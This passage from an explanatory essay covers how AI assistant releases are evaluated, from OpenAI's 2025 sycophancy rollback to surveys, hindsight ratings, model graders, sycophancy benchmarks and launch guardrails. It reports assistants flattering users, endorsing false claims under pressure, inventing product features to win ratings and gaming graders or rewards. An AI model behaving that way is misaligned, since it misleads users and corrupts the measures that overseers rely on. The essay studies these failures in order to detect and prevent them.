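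The goal didn't require flattery, since faster replies or better images could also attract users. OpenAI was also still working on safety, and on October 3 it released an update that reduced inadequate replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*. But a product manager who needs 5% more daily users has a reason to launch a version like HH despite doubts about it.

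In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", as Schechner and colleagues report. He said OpenAI should be, for example, at the top of LMArena. The company said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback wouldn't have too much influence, and that it balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing. That policy is sensible, but its effect depends on who decides when the signals conflict, as they did in April 2025, when OpenAI followed user feedback over expert review.

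Safety researchers also had trouble influencing the product in other ways. After the study with MIT linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness, some of them suggested reminding users to take breaks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI introduced the reminders months later, in August 2025. The criticism of the study was partly fair, but a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so it should need less evidence than a drug or a permanent restriction.

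### Questions for a launch review

1. What changed, and did anyone test the changes together? If the combination behaves differently from its parts, test versions that leave out one change at a time.

2. What bad behaviour could produce these good results? For each measure that rose, name one way to raise it without helping anyone, and show the test that would detect it. For HH, a reviewer might have written "praises everything" next to the thumbs score and found that no such test existed.

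3. Which results would stop the launch? Write them down before the A/B test begins, including any guardrail metrics. Otherwise people will be tempted to explain away a bad result because users like the new version.

4. What did the testers dislike? Ask for actual replies as well as a general impression, and have someone who doesn't work on the release look for more of the same. If the testers can't yet explain what bothers them, give them a few days to find out.

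5. How does the candidate compare with an older version? If each of five updates makes the assistant endorse bad plans three percentage points more often, no single comparison looks alarming, but the total rise is 15 points. Keep one old version as a fixed reference.

6. Who might be worse off? Check people in distress, heavy users and people asking for personal advice separately, and recruit enough of them for the comparison to mean something.

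7. Who makes the final decision, and what are they responsible for? Someone whose goal is 5% more daily users shouldn't be the only person who can overrule a tester. Record the decision and the reasons, so that the company can later find out whether its testers or its metrics were right more often.

8. How will the company undo the launch? OpenAI went from a small test to all users in two days and needed about a day for the full rollback. A release to 1% of users for a week would expose fewer people to a mistake and give complaints time to arrive. The team should also test the version it plans to restore, in case that one flatters people too.

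## Collecting evidence that is harder to game

In April 2025, OpenAI's evidence about how users received its new model came from clicks, choices between replies and usage figures. A team can also survey randomly chosen users, ask for ratings later, check outcomes, have a model grade conversations, keep some people on the old version, and test for specific bad behaviour. All of these can be gamed, but each makes some of the tricks described so far harder.

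### Asking people chosen at random

In a random survey, the company chooses whom to ask and knows who didn't answer, whereas thumbs buttons count only the users who choose to click. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) explains how LinkedIn runs such surveys for its "net promoter score", which measures how likely people are to recommend a product and ranges from −100 to 100.

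The company should select people, not visits. If it surveys 5% of each day's users, someone who visits once a month has a 5% chance of getting the survey that month, while someone who visits on 20 days has a 64% chance. When LinkedIn surveys members about a particular feature, it therefore considers each member only the first time she uses that feature in a month. It also waits at least 30 days before emailing the same person another survey.

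Most people ignore the question. In LinkedIn's mobile apps, about 0.6% responded, which is no higher than the rate of thumbs clicks in Google's coding assistant. But LinkedIn could compare the people who answered with those who didn't. In the US, 0.96% of active job seekers responded, compared with 0.16% of other members, and the job seekers' score was 22 points higher. If job seekers were 20% of members, they would be 60% of respondents, and the raw score would be about nine points too high. The kind of weighting that helps with thumbs ratings also removes this error. LinkedIn weighted responses by members' job-seeking status and activity level, which lowered the US score by 6.5 points and the Indian score by 0.6.

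A finer method uses logs to estimate each person's chance of answering, then weights each answer by the inverse of that chance. An answer from someone with a 0.5% chance then counts for 200 people, and one from someone with a 2% chance counts for 50. *Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017) applied this method to a survey of Wikipedia's readers, and *USM* (2024) applied it to satisfaction surveys on a video platform.

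As with thumbs ratings, neither method can correct for differences that the logs don't show. If a share r of people respond, with an average score of μᵣ, and the silent ones would have averaged μₙ, then

true average − respondents' average = (1 − r)(μₙ − μᵣ).

With a response rate r of 0.6%, nearly the whole difference between respondents and silent users becomes error. Duan and colleagues say they don't know how much bias remained after weighting, and that finding out would require reaching the silent users some other way. A team could do this by paying a small random sample of them to answer. Suppose 6% of users answer a survey and 80% of those are satisfied. The team then pays 300 randomly chosen silent users to answer, nearly all do, and 60% are satisfied. A better estimate of satisfaction among all users is then 0.06 × 80% + 0.94 × 60%, or about 61%.

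Surveys also interrupt people. In LinkedIn's A/B tests, they lowered business metrics in the short term, though the effect disappeared when the gaps between surveys were long enough. A company can still game a survey through its wording or timing. Comparing two versions is harder, because people who dislike a redesign are especially likely to respond once they have it. Even when respondents are chosen at random, those who have believed the assistant's flattery may still give it high ratings.

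### Asking again once the outcome is known

The woman with the home office could rate the advice properly once the tax authority had decided. To collect such ratings, a team can estimate at the end of a conversation when the result should be known, and ask the user for a rating then. The team should include the original reply with the request, because the writing experiment showed that people forget quickly.

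Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether ratings given in hindsight also make better training data. Their chatbot advised shoppers who had a specific requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. For training, a language model played the shopper, chose a product or none, and compared the service of two chatbots. The model judged them right after the purchase decision in one condition, and in the other only after learning whether the product met the requirement.

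With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' results got worse, partly because the chatbot learned to claim features that products didn't have. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two trained chatbots. Each person rated the chatbot, found out whether the purchase was suitable, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to return the product. "Benefit" in the table is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one:

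| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on the first rating would have shown no clear difference. Asking the same people the same question a few minutes later revealed a gap of more than a point.

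The method works because the chatbot's sales pitch doesn't affect the simulated outcome. Exaggerating a television's resolution may raise a shopper's hopes, but the simulated outcome is still based on the actual television. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation is imperfect, because the chatbot still gains nothing by distorting the shopper's expectations.

But the outcomes came from a table of product features, and nobody spent money or waited. Simulating a tax decision or the end of a quarrel would be much harder. Shoppers who bought nothing also learned nothing new, so the second rating would not penalize a chatbot for talking someone out of a good purchase. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained exploited a similar loophole. Real delayed ratings will have further gaps, because some users will have left and others will never discover that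 the advice was wrong.

### Checking whether the task got done

For some tasks, a team can check the result without asking users to rate it. For example, a company can check whether a refund arrived, and Cursor can see whether developers keep an edit. When there is no such result to check, a team can look for users who return within a week with the same question.

Requests for a revision made up half of all signs of dissatisfaction in the conversations that *WildFeedback* (2024) examined, but such a request isn't always a complaint. Someone who asks for a shorter letter may have been quite happy with the long one. The team should read a sample of these requests and count only cases in which the original problem remained.

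The rate of repeated questions can also fall because more people give up. Suppose 1,000 people ask each version of an assistant how to cancel a subscription. With version A, 700 succeed, 200 ask again and 100 give up. With version B, 650 succeed, 100 ask again and 250 give up, perhaps because the answer was long and discouraging. Version B halves the number of repeated questions, but fewer people cancel. To notice this, the team has to measure what share of all the people who asked managed to cancel.

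The same denominator helps when outcomes are used as a training reward, because it rules out loopholes like Composer's broken tool calls. A coding agent might also write code that passes only the tests it can see, so the team should keep some tests hidden. The bigger drawback is that each kind of task needs its own check, and many conversations, such as one about whether to forgive a sister, have no result that a company could or should record.

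### Having a model read the conversations

A language model can grade conversations on any subject, including those of people who never click or answer surveys. Anthropic did this when it looked for replies that might distort users' beliefs. Microsoft's SPUR method, which Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, introduced, goes a step further and has the model write the rubric as well:

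1. GPT-4 reads conversations that users rated with a thumb and lists up to three signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in each.
2. It condenses these lists, batch by batch, into a short rubric.
3. It uses the rubric to score conversations without ratings.

A curious follow-up question might count in the assistant's favour, and rephrasing the same question might count against it. A team can also use the itemised score to see why people were unhappy, which they can't learn from a thumbs-down alone.

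SPUR learns its rubric from people who clicked, though, and it estimates whether users were pleased. The similar rubric in *WildFeedback* treats "compliance", meaning that the user follows the assistant's suggestions, as a sign of satisfaction. By that standard, a person who sends a break-up message the assistant wrote counts as satisfied, even if she regrets it the next day. To assess whether users benefited, a team has to write different questions, such as whether the reply corrected a false belief that mattered to the decision.

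The published accuracy figures for such graders can be misleading. *WildFeedback* reports that GPT-4 detected satisfaction with 91.7% accuracy, and with precision and recall of about 73%. Together, these figures imply that only about 15% of the messages expressed satisfaction, so a grader that always answered "no" would have been right about 85% of the time. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), manual reviews matched a model's satisfaction scores in over 87% of cases. But the reviewers, like the model, were outsiders reading transcripts, and outsiders' judgments were a poor guide to users' own ratings in the study of recipes and repairs.

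Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on choosing the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, where experts had recorded their preferences, the best models agreed with the experts about 85% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance, was only about 0.5. Ties, which the percentage leaves out, probably explain part of that gap. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a team can't pick a grader from a general ranking.

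Agreement with the users themselves is lower. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested graders on 6,474 replies that 90 people had rated from 1 to 5 during tasks such as planning trips and meals. A SPUR-style grader's scores had a correlation of 0.13 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.16 to 0.21 for four other general graders. The comparison is a little unfair to SPUR, which gave only a yes or no that the researchers converted into a 4 or a 3, and it was the best of the five at finding dissatisfied users. A grader that also had each person's earlier ratings reached 0.36. But reusing a person's score from a similar earlier conversation reached 0.33, so much of the improvement may come from knowing how strict each person is.

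For an A/B test this is less damaging than it looks. Random assignment gives both versions about the same mix of strict and lenient people, and random errors average out over thousands of conversations. Errors that favour one version don't. The known biases of model graders include:

- **Order.** Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B favoured the answer in one position 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 62%, although both were highly consistent when they repeated a judgement. Consistency is therefore no proof of accuracy. Showing each pair in both orders exposes the problem.
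- **Length.** *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the bias towards longer answers at 10–20%, based on earlier work. Norman and colleagues found almost none in any of their 21 models, so it may have largely disappeared, at least for the one rubric they used.
- **Family and tone.** *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* also lists a preference for answers from the grader's own model family, and for a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

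A team can correct for a grader's average error by having people label a few hundred conversations. If the grader catches a share c of the real failures and wrongly flags a share f of the good conversations, then

true failure rate = (flagged rate − f) / (c − f).

Suppose c is 80%, f is 5% and the grader flags 12% of the old version's conversations. The true failure rate is then about 9.3%. The grader flags 9% of the new version's conversations, which implies a true rate of 5.3% if c and f haven't changed. But if the new version makes its mistakes in a more confident tone and the grader now catches only half of them, the true rate is 8.9%, barely lower than before. The team therefore needs fresh human labels for every version, especially if it trained that version on the grader's scores, because an assistant can learn the phrases that a grader rewards.

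At April 2026 prices, the models that Norman and colleagues tested cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens, so grading 100,000 conversations of 4,000 tokens each would cost between $60 and $2,000, plus a little for the verdicts. The human labels may well cost more, and long rubrics don't remove the need for them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even in advanced models when they checked detailed criteria for research and coding tasks. Checking several criteria at once saved money but was less accurate. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements helped, but the gains shrank as more judgements were added.

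### Keeping the old version for months

When a company launches a new version, it can leave a small random group of users on the old one. Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and keep a "holdout" group out of all of them to measure the tests' combined effect over time.

People's habits change slowly, so a two-week test can miss the change. The Google paper *Focus on the Long-Term* studied this in search advertising. Users who see poor advertisements gradually learn to ignore all advertisements, so showing more of them can raise revenue at first and lower it later. According to the blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), Google halved its advertising on mobile devices as a result.

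To isolate what users had learned, Google compared people who had lived with a change for a long time with people who got it for a single day. On that day both groups saw the same thing, so any difference in clicking came from habit. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) shows that, after ten such changes, users' willingness to click settled at a new level along roughly exponential curves. The total effect after t days then looks like

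a + b(1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where a is the immediate effect, b is the effect of changed habits, and τ sets how quickly habits change. Suppose a more flattering assistant raises return visits by 2% at once (a = 2), but people tire of the praise, which eventually costs 4% (b = −4), with τ at 45 days. After two weeks the team sees a gain of 0.9%. After 90 days it sees a loss of 1.5%.

A long comparison can also reveal the combined effect of many small changes, but it can't show which update was responsible, so the team still needs ordinary A/B tests.

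Many people leave over several months, so a fair comparison includes everyone originally assigned to each version. If 10,000 people start with a version that satisfies 70% of them, and 2,000 of the dissatisfied ones quit, satisfaction among those who remain rises to 87.5% even though nobody has become happier.

The old version also costs money to run, and its users miss real improvements. A company shouldn't withhold a safety fix from them, but each fix makes the comparison harder to interpret. Waiting also doesn't help if the team measures the wrong thing. Flattery that people don't tire of would keep return visits high for months, so the company should survey both groups or test how well they do without the assistant.

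### Testing for bad behaviour directly

All the methods described so far need users, and some take months. A behaviour test can run before anyone outside the company has seen the model. The team writes situations likely to trigger a particular fault, collects the replies and has people or another model grade them. Such a test might have measured what made OpenAI's expert testers uneasy.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of manipulation. Graders found sycophancy in 13% of the relevant replies and "user retention" in 77%, with the retention rate varying from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the rates don't describe ordinary use because the prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour. *DarkBench* defines "user retention" as fostering a false sense of friendship,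 so a model could pass and still end every answer with a teaser. To test for such teasers, a team could borrow the scripted goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues sent to companion apps, or use the category for attempts to keep someone engaged after the question has been answered in *INTIMA* (2025), a test of companionship behaviour.

Recent sycophancy tests use whole conversations. In Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, a language model plays a user who is wrong and won't accept correction. It argues for up to 25 turns, and the test ends early if the assistant asserts the false claim as its own view. The table shows how often assistants had done so, for 100 factual errors and 100 stereotypes:

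| Model | Factual error, 5 turns | Factual error, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The factual columns include the 2–8% of cases in which the model didn't give the correct answer even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the grader, which may have biased its own result, although a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. This is a stress test, since few real users argue for 25 turns about questions such as how traffic lights detect cars. But a five-turn test would have missed GPT-5.6 Terra's later failures on stereotypes and given it a perfect result.

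*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used shorter conversations of five user messages and also graded whether the assistant acknowledged what the user was feeling. Of eight current models, Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic, failing 26% of the scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most, failing 64%. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, partly because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one that a DeepSeek model had already failed.

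An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini's sycophancy failures from 64% to 7%, but its coldness, meaning failures to respond properly to the user's feelings, rose from 5.5% to 42%. For GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy fell from 27% to 3% and coldness rose from 1% to 15.5%. A team that tested only for sycophancy would have missed the rise in coldness. A third instruction, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, cut Gemini's sycophancy to 25% without making it colder. The researchers had tuned that instruction by hand to their own rubric, so it may work less well elsewhere.

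Results also depend on the test conditions and the model version, so a good result for one version does not guarantee a good result for the next. HumaneBench tests whether models protect users' well-being in 800 scenarios, according to Built In. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably by default, but 67% turned harmful after a simple instruction to disregard people's interests. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

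The simplest way to game a behaviour test is to train on it. Kran and colleagues recommend using DarkBench to fine-tune models, which might reduce the behaviour it tests for but would make the benchmark much less useful for measuring the improvement. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against training on their grader, because a model would learn to satisfy the grader's interpretation of ten rules. A team can train on test scenarios and still measure the result if it writes two separate sets, trains on one and keeps the other from everyone who works on the model. It should also add new scenarios regularly to cover faults that nobody had thought to test for.

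### The methods side by side

| Method | Delay | Main cost | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey | Days to weeks | Interrupting users, paying some to answer | All kinds of users, if enough respond | Flattered or misled users still report satisfaction |
| Delayed rating | Until the result is known | Tracking and reminding people | Tasks whose result the user will see | Some users leave or never find out |
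| Task outcome | Minutes to months | A separate check for each kind of task | Code, bookings and other checkable work | Success can rise if hard tasks drop out of the count |
| Rubric grading | Hours | Human labels for each version | Nearly every conversation | The assistant can learn what the grader rewards |
| Long-running comparison | Months | Running the old version and withholding improvements | Slow and cumulative effects | It doesn't identify the responsible update |
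| Behaviour test | Hours, before launch | Writing and renewing scenarios | Faults that someone anticipated | Developers can train the model to pass |

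## Combining several measures into one decision

A team that uses several of these methods will sometimes get conflicting results and still have to decide whether to launch. Averaging everything into one score only creates another number that can be gamed. The team needs rules for which measures can justify a launch, which can stop one, and which should only prompt further investigation.

### Bing's profitable bug

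*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave people very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again because they hadn't found what they wanted, and clicked on advertisements because the ordinary results were worse. Bing's executives had made its share of all searches and its revenue per search two of their top goals, so the bug looked like a success by those measures.

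To see what had gone wrong, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session).

The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show which version is better. Sessions per user should go up, because satisfied people come back (a session ends after 30 minutes without activity). Queries per session should go down, because people stop searching when they find the answer. But people also stop when they give up, so fewer queries are good only if the user has completed the task.

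Suppose people have ten sessions a month with two queries each, or 20 queries in total. With a worse version of the product, they have only nine sessions and need 2.4 queries in each. The total rises to 21.6 queries, although both measures have gotten worse.

Sessions per user is a better measure, but it reacts slowly. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013), Microsoft researchers deliberately gave about half of 2.2 million users worse search rankings for 47 days. Queries per session rose by over 2% on the first day. Sessions per user also rose for three days before they began to fall, and the fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. A team that stopped the test after three days would have seen both numbers go up. The share of queries that led to a click and a stay of more than 30 seconds dropped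 immediately, so a team that also tracked this share could have caught the problem quickly.

### Whether the same rule suits a chatbot

Bing's rule also works well for AI assistants when the task has a clear end. Someone who needs a spreadsheet formula should get it in a few messages and return when she has another problem. But a student who spends 40 messages working through a proof may be getting the help she wants.

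*MemUse* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember earlier conversations, shows why combining measures is difficult. Over four months, sessions per user fell from 13.4 to 10.3 a month, while the number of words users wrote per session rose from 152 to 245. The paper interprets this as deepening engagement, but under Bing's rule it would count as a warning. Neither interpretation is reliable, because participants had a monthly target of 2,000 words and could meet it in fewer, longer sessions.

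Return visits are also easier to inflate in a chatbot. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a system that suggests personalised ways to start a conversation, and counts sessions per user and active days among its measures of success. The suggestions may help people who don't know what to ask, but sessions can rise simply because users were prompted to start them. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew also raised daily return visits, according to employees. It isn't clear that more sessions or longer ones are good for someone who uses a chatbot for companionship.

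Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to identify tasks. A chatbot company can now use a language model to sort conversations into tasks and have people check a sample. It could then try to increase tasks solved per user while reducing the messages needed for each task. It could judge conversations without a task separately.

### Criteria, guardrails and vetoes

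An overall evaluation criterion (OEC) is the measure a team uses to decide whether a version has succeeded. It can be a single metric, such as solved tasks per user, or a weighted combination of several. Guardrail metrics limit what the team may sacrifice to improve the OEC. A veto is a result that stops the launch no matter how good the OEC looks.

Guardrails don't all need to block a change. *AgentX* (2026), which describes AI agents that run experiments on a recommender system, uses three levels. Severe deterioration blocks a change, a moderate warning sends it to a human reviewer, and some measures are only monitored. This avoids discarding a good version because of one noisy measure.

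A team also has to decide what counts as passing. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) proposes launching only if a success metric is significantly better and every guardrail is significantly "non-inferior", which means that the data rule out a fall larger than the team has agreed to accept. This is stricter than requiring no significant fall, a rule that a team could meet by running tests too small to detect one. Suppose the team will accept a 5% fall in accuracy, and the test measures a 2% fall with a margin of error of six points. The fall isn't significant, but it could be as large as 8%, so the guardrail hasn't passed.

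The stricter rule needs more data. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all. For an 80% chance of passing all five, it needs about a 96% chance of passing each one. A few well-measured guardrails are therefore more useful than 20 poorly measured ones.

### A weighted sum against a floor

The rule for combining measures can change which version is chosen, as the Meta versions trained on heart reactions show. The aggressive version gained 28% in hearts and lost 16% in helpfulness, while the moderate one gained 9.7% and lost 4%. With equal weights, the aggressive version ranks higher, scoring 28 − 16 = 12 against 9.7 − 4 = 5.7. If helpfulness may fall by at most 5%, only the moderate version qualifies.

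Equal weights aren't neutral, because the choice of weights determines which version is best. Suppose a 1% change in helpfulness is worth as much as a w% change in hearts. The aggressive version is best if w is below about 1.5, which includes equal weights (w = 1). The moderate version is best if w is between 1.5 and 2.4. Above that, Meta should have kept the baseline.

The percentages also measure different things, which is a good reason not to add them together. In the A/B test, the 28% was about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The 16% is a fall in a reward model's average score from 1.53 to 1.28, on a scale whose zero is arbitrary. If Meta had added 10 to every score, the same replies would have shown a fall of about 2%.

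Shifting the scale also causes a problem for the floor, because both versions would then pass. The team should state the floor in interpretable units, such as how often annotators prefer the new version's reply to the baseline's. By the earlier estimate, they would prefer the aggressive version's reply about 44% of the time and the moderate version's about 48%. A floor of 47% would then reject the aggressive version and pass the moderate one, wherever the scale starts.

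Floors also have an advantage over sums when people or training methods optimize the score. In a sum, enough extra hearts can make up for any loss. A version with 100% more hearts and 80% less helpfulness would score 20, higher than both of Meta's versions. With a floor on helpfulness, a version that falls below it is rejected however many hearts it gets.

But a floor treats a loss of 4.9% the same as no loss, so a team can use up the allowance in every release. This is another reason to keep a fixed older version for comparison. The choice of floors also matters. Safety violations rose by more than one point in both of Meta's versions, so a one-point limit would have blocked both.

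A floor can also lead to a better design. Bing wanted to add links to its advertisements and required the change to raise revenue without harming key measures of user engagement. The links raised revenue but hurt those measures, probably because they took up too much space. Bing then showed fewer advertisements per query, which made the overall effect on users neutral and still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year.

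### Choosing measures from past experiments

A company can set the weights by checking which quick measures in its old A/B tests predicted the slow one it cares about, often called the "north star". Large platforms run thousands of tests a year, so they have plenty of examples.

In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (2023), Zito, Greaves and colleagues at Google examined 70 measures in over 300 experiments on a recommender system. They wanted to predict long-term daily active users. Measures that were sensitive to changes tended to predict this poorly, so the researchers looked for combinations with the best trade-off between sensitivity and predictive accuracy. They then tested their chosen combination on more than 500 later experiments. It gave a significant result 8.5 times as often as the short-term count of daily active users. When the long-term count changed significantly, the combination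 detected the change 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the short-term count. It never gave a significant result in the wrong direction in those experiments, and did so in under 1% of experiments in other analyses.

The best combination depends on the size of the test. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as

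quality = ρ / √(1 + noise/signal).

Here ρ is the correlation between true effects on the proxy and on the north star, "noise" is the variance from measurement error in the test, and "signal" is the variance of true effects on the proxy between tests. A well-aligned but noisy measure with ρ = 0.9 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8 has a quality of 0.30. A less aligned measure with ρ = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.56 has a higher quality, 0.40. With 16 times as many users, the ratios shrink by a factor of 16 and the qualities rise to 0.73 and 0.49, so the team should switch to the well-aligned measure. On 307 A/B tests, weights that adapted to the size of each test scored 0.67 on a scale that rewards agreement with the north star and penalises contradictions. An earlier method with fixed weights and the best single measure both scored 0.61.

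*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) applies the same idea to cases where a team can observe both the proxy and the north star, but the two give conflicting results. Netflix uses a blend that gives the north star more weight as the test gets larger.

Netflix has also compared whole launch rules. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) estimated how much 123 past tests would have improved the north star under each rule. Adding up the winners' measured gains overstates the improvement, because some won by luck, so they chose each winner using some of the users and measured its gain on the rest. They estimated that a new rule would have produced about 33% more improvement. Netflix adopted it, although the evidence was only suggestive (p-values of 0.07 to 0.09).

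Short tests can substitute for longer ones fairly well. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions from 14 days of data agreed with 63-day results about 95% of the time in 200 Netflix tests. That figure overstates how useful the predictions are, because about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. Launch decisions are a better test. Of the launches recommended from the 14-day data, 79% were right by the 63-day standard and none turned out significantly harmful. The recommendations included 65% of the versions worth launching.

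Flattery could plausibly raise a chatbot's engagement at first and lower it later. For *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Most thought that effects rarely change sign over time, but they said this happens more often with changes to content quality. Facebook, for example, stopped using some quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and overtook the comparison group's within three months. The experts dealt mainly with feeds and search engines, so chatbots may not follow the same pattern.

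Learned proxies also stop working when people game them. One expert described a platform where activity after 7 days had predicted activity after 60 days. If the platform starts sending everyone a notification every seventh day, the early figure rises but no longer predicts the later one. Zito and colleagues recommend refitting the weights regularly, which Google does every five or six months, and using a holdout group to check the combined effect of all the launches.

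For an AI assistant, the bigger limitation is the choice of north star metric. Daily active users and retention are business outcomes, and a proxy that predicts them perfectly will favour flattery if flattery brings people back. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) applies similar methods to a conversational assistant, but it predicts engagement per session. To learn a proxy for benefit to users, a company would need many past tests in which it had measured that benefit. Sigerson and colleagues point out that fitting weights from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as there are measures to weigh. A company with six such experiments would do better with a simple rule that people understand.

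### Auditing a score that has risen

When a feedback score rises, the team should find out why before counting it as a success. It can first check who was in the test and who had a chance to respond. If two million users should have split evenly between two versions but one has 1,003,000, the imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance, and Kohavi and colleagues advise looking for a bug. The team should also confirm that both versions asked for ratings at the same moments and that the score's denominator hasn't changed.

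The next check is the type of use. Suppose 0.05% of replies about work receive a heart, compared with 0.30% of replies in personal conversations. If personal conversations grow from 20% to 30% of replies, the overall rate rises from 0.10% to 0.125%, a 25% gain, even though the rate for each type stays the same. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because a chattier version of the assistant can change what people talk about. *PROXIMA* (2026) offers a more formal audit that scores a proxy's reliability and looks for groups of users in which it fails.

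If the rise remains after these checks, the team can measure what changed in the replies. Han and colleagues checked length and found that it had changed by only 1–2%. A sentiment classifier showed a more positive tone, and counts showed the extra goodbyes and missing follow-up questions. Nie and colleagues also track preachy replies and ignored instructions in Meta's AI characters. Counts like these take little effort, but they miss changes that nobody thought to count.

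For everything else, people have to read conversations. If a new habit appears in 2% of replies, a random sample of 150 replies has a 95% chance of including it. The readers shouldn't know which version wrote which reply, and the sample should include conversations that nobody rated.

Finally, the team should keep at least one measure of benefit out of training and avoid using it to choose among dozens of candidates, which would reward lucky scores. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* describes a useful precaution. Its evaluator was frozen before the A/B tests that checked it began, so nobody could adjust it to fit the results.

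### Objections to scorecards

A list of measures can make a contestable decision look like arithmetic. Someone has to decide how many wrong answers a more pleasant tone is worth, and that choice is hard to see in a weight of 0.3. It is also hard to see in a floor, since a limit of 5% is a judgement too. Zito and colleagues openly say that they choose the final weights partly on "product considerations". A team can't avoid such judgements, but it can write them as trades that outsiders can understand and dispute, such as "we will accept one more needless refusal per 1,000 replies to prevent one dangerous answer".

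Using many measures also gives a team more chances to find an improvement that isn't real. With 20 unrelated measures and a 5% false-positive rate for each, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The team can limit this risk by naming the OEC before the test, correcting for the number of success metrics and reporting every result. It can also check how reliable each measure has been. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) proposes using past experiments to count how often a metric showed a false effect, missed a real one or got the direction wrong.

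The most serious objection to floors is that a company under pressure will ignore them. No formula can prevent that, and Sigerson and colleagues report that measured effects are only one of several inputs into launch decisions. Sometimes an override is right, for example when a logging error made a guardrail fail. But a written floor at least makes an override visible. The company should record who approved the override and why, as with any disputed launch, and can set a date for checking the outcome.

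### A scorecard for an invented launch

Suppose a company tests version 8 of a general assistant against version 7 for two weeks. The new version is better at spreadsheets and has a warmer tone. Before the test, the team sets a limit for each guardrail, and a guardrail passes only if its whole 95% interval stays within that limit.

| Measure and role | Version 7 | Version 8 | Change (95% interval) | Limit | Result |
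|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OEC:** checkable tasks solved | 62.0% | 63.1% | +1.1 points (0.4 to 1.8) | Above 0 | Pass |
| **Veto:** tells a user to stop prescribed medicine, 1,000 test conversations | 0 | 0 | None | No cases | Pass |
| **Guardrail:** replies with a factual error, graded by people | 4.0% | 3.8% | −0.2 points (−1.2 to 0.8) | At most +1 point | Pass |
| **Guardrail:** endorses a bad plan, 4,000 test scenarios | 12% | 17% | +5.0 points (3.5 to 6.5) | At most +3 points | Fail |
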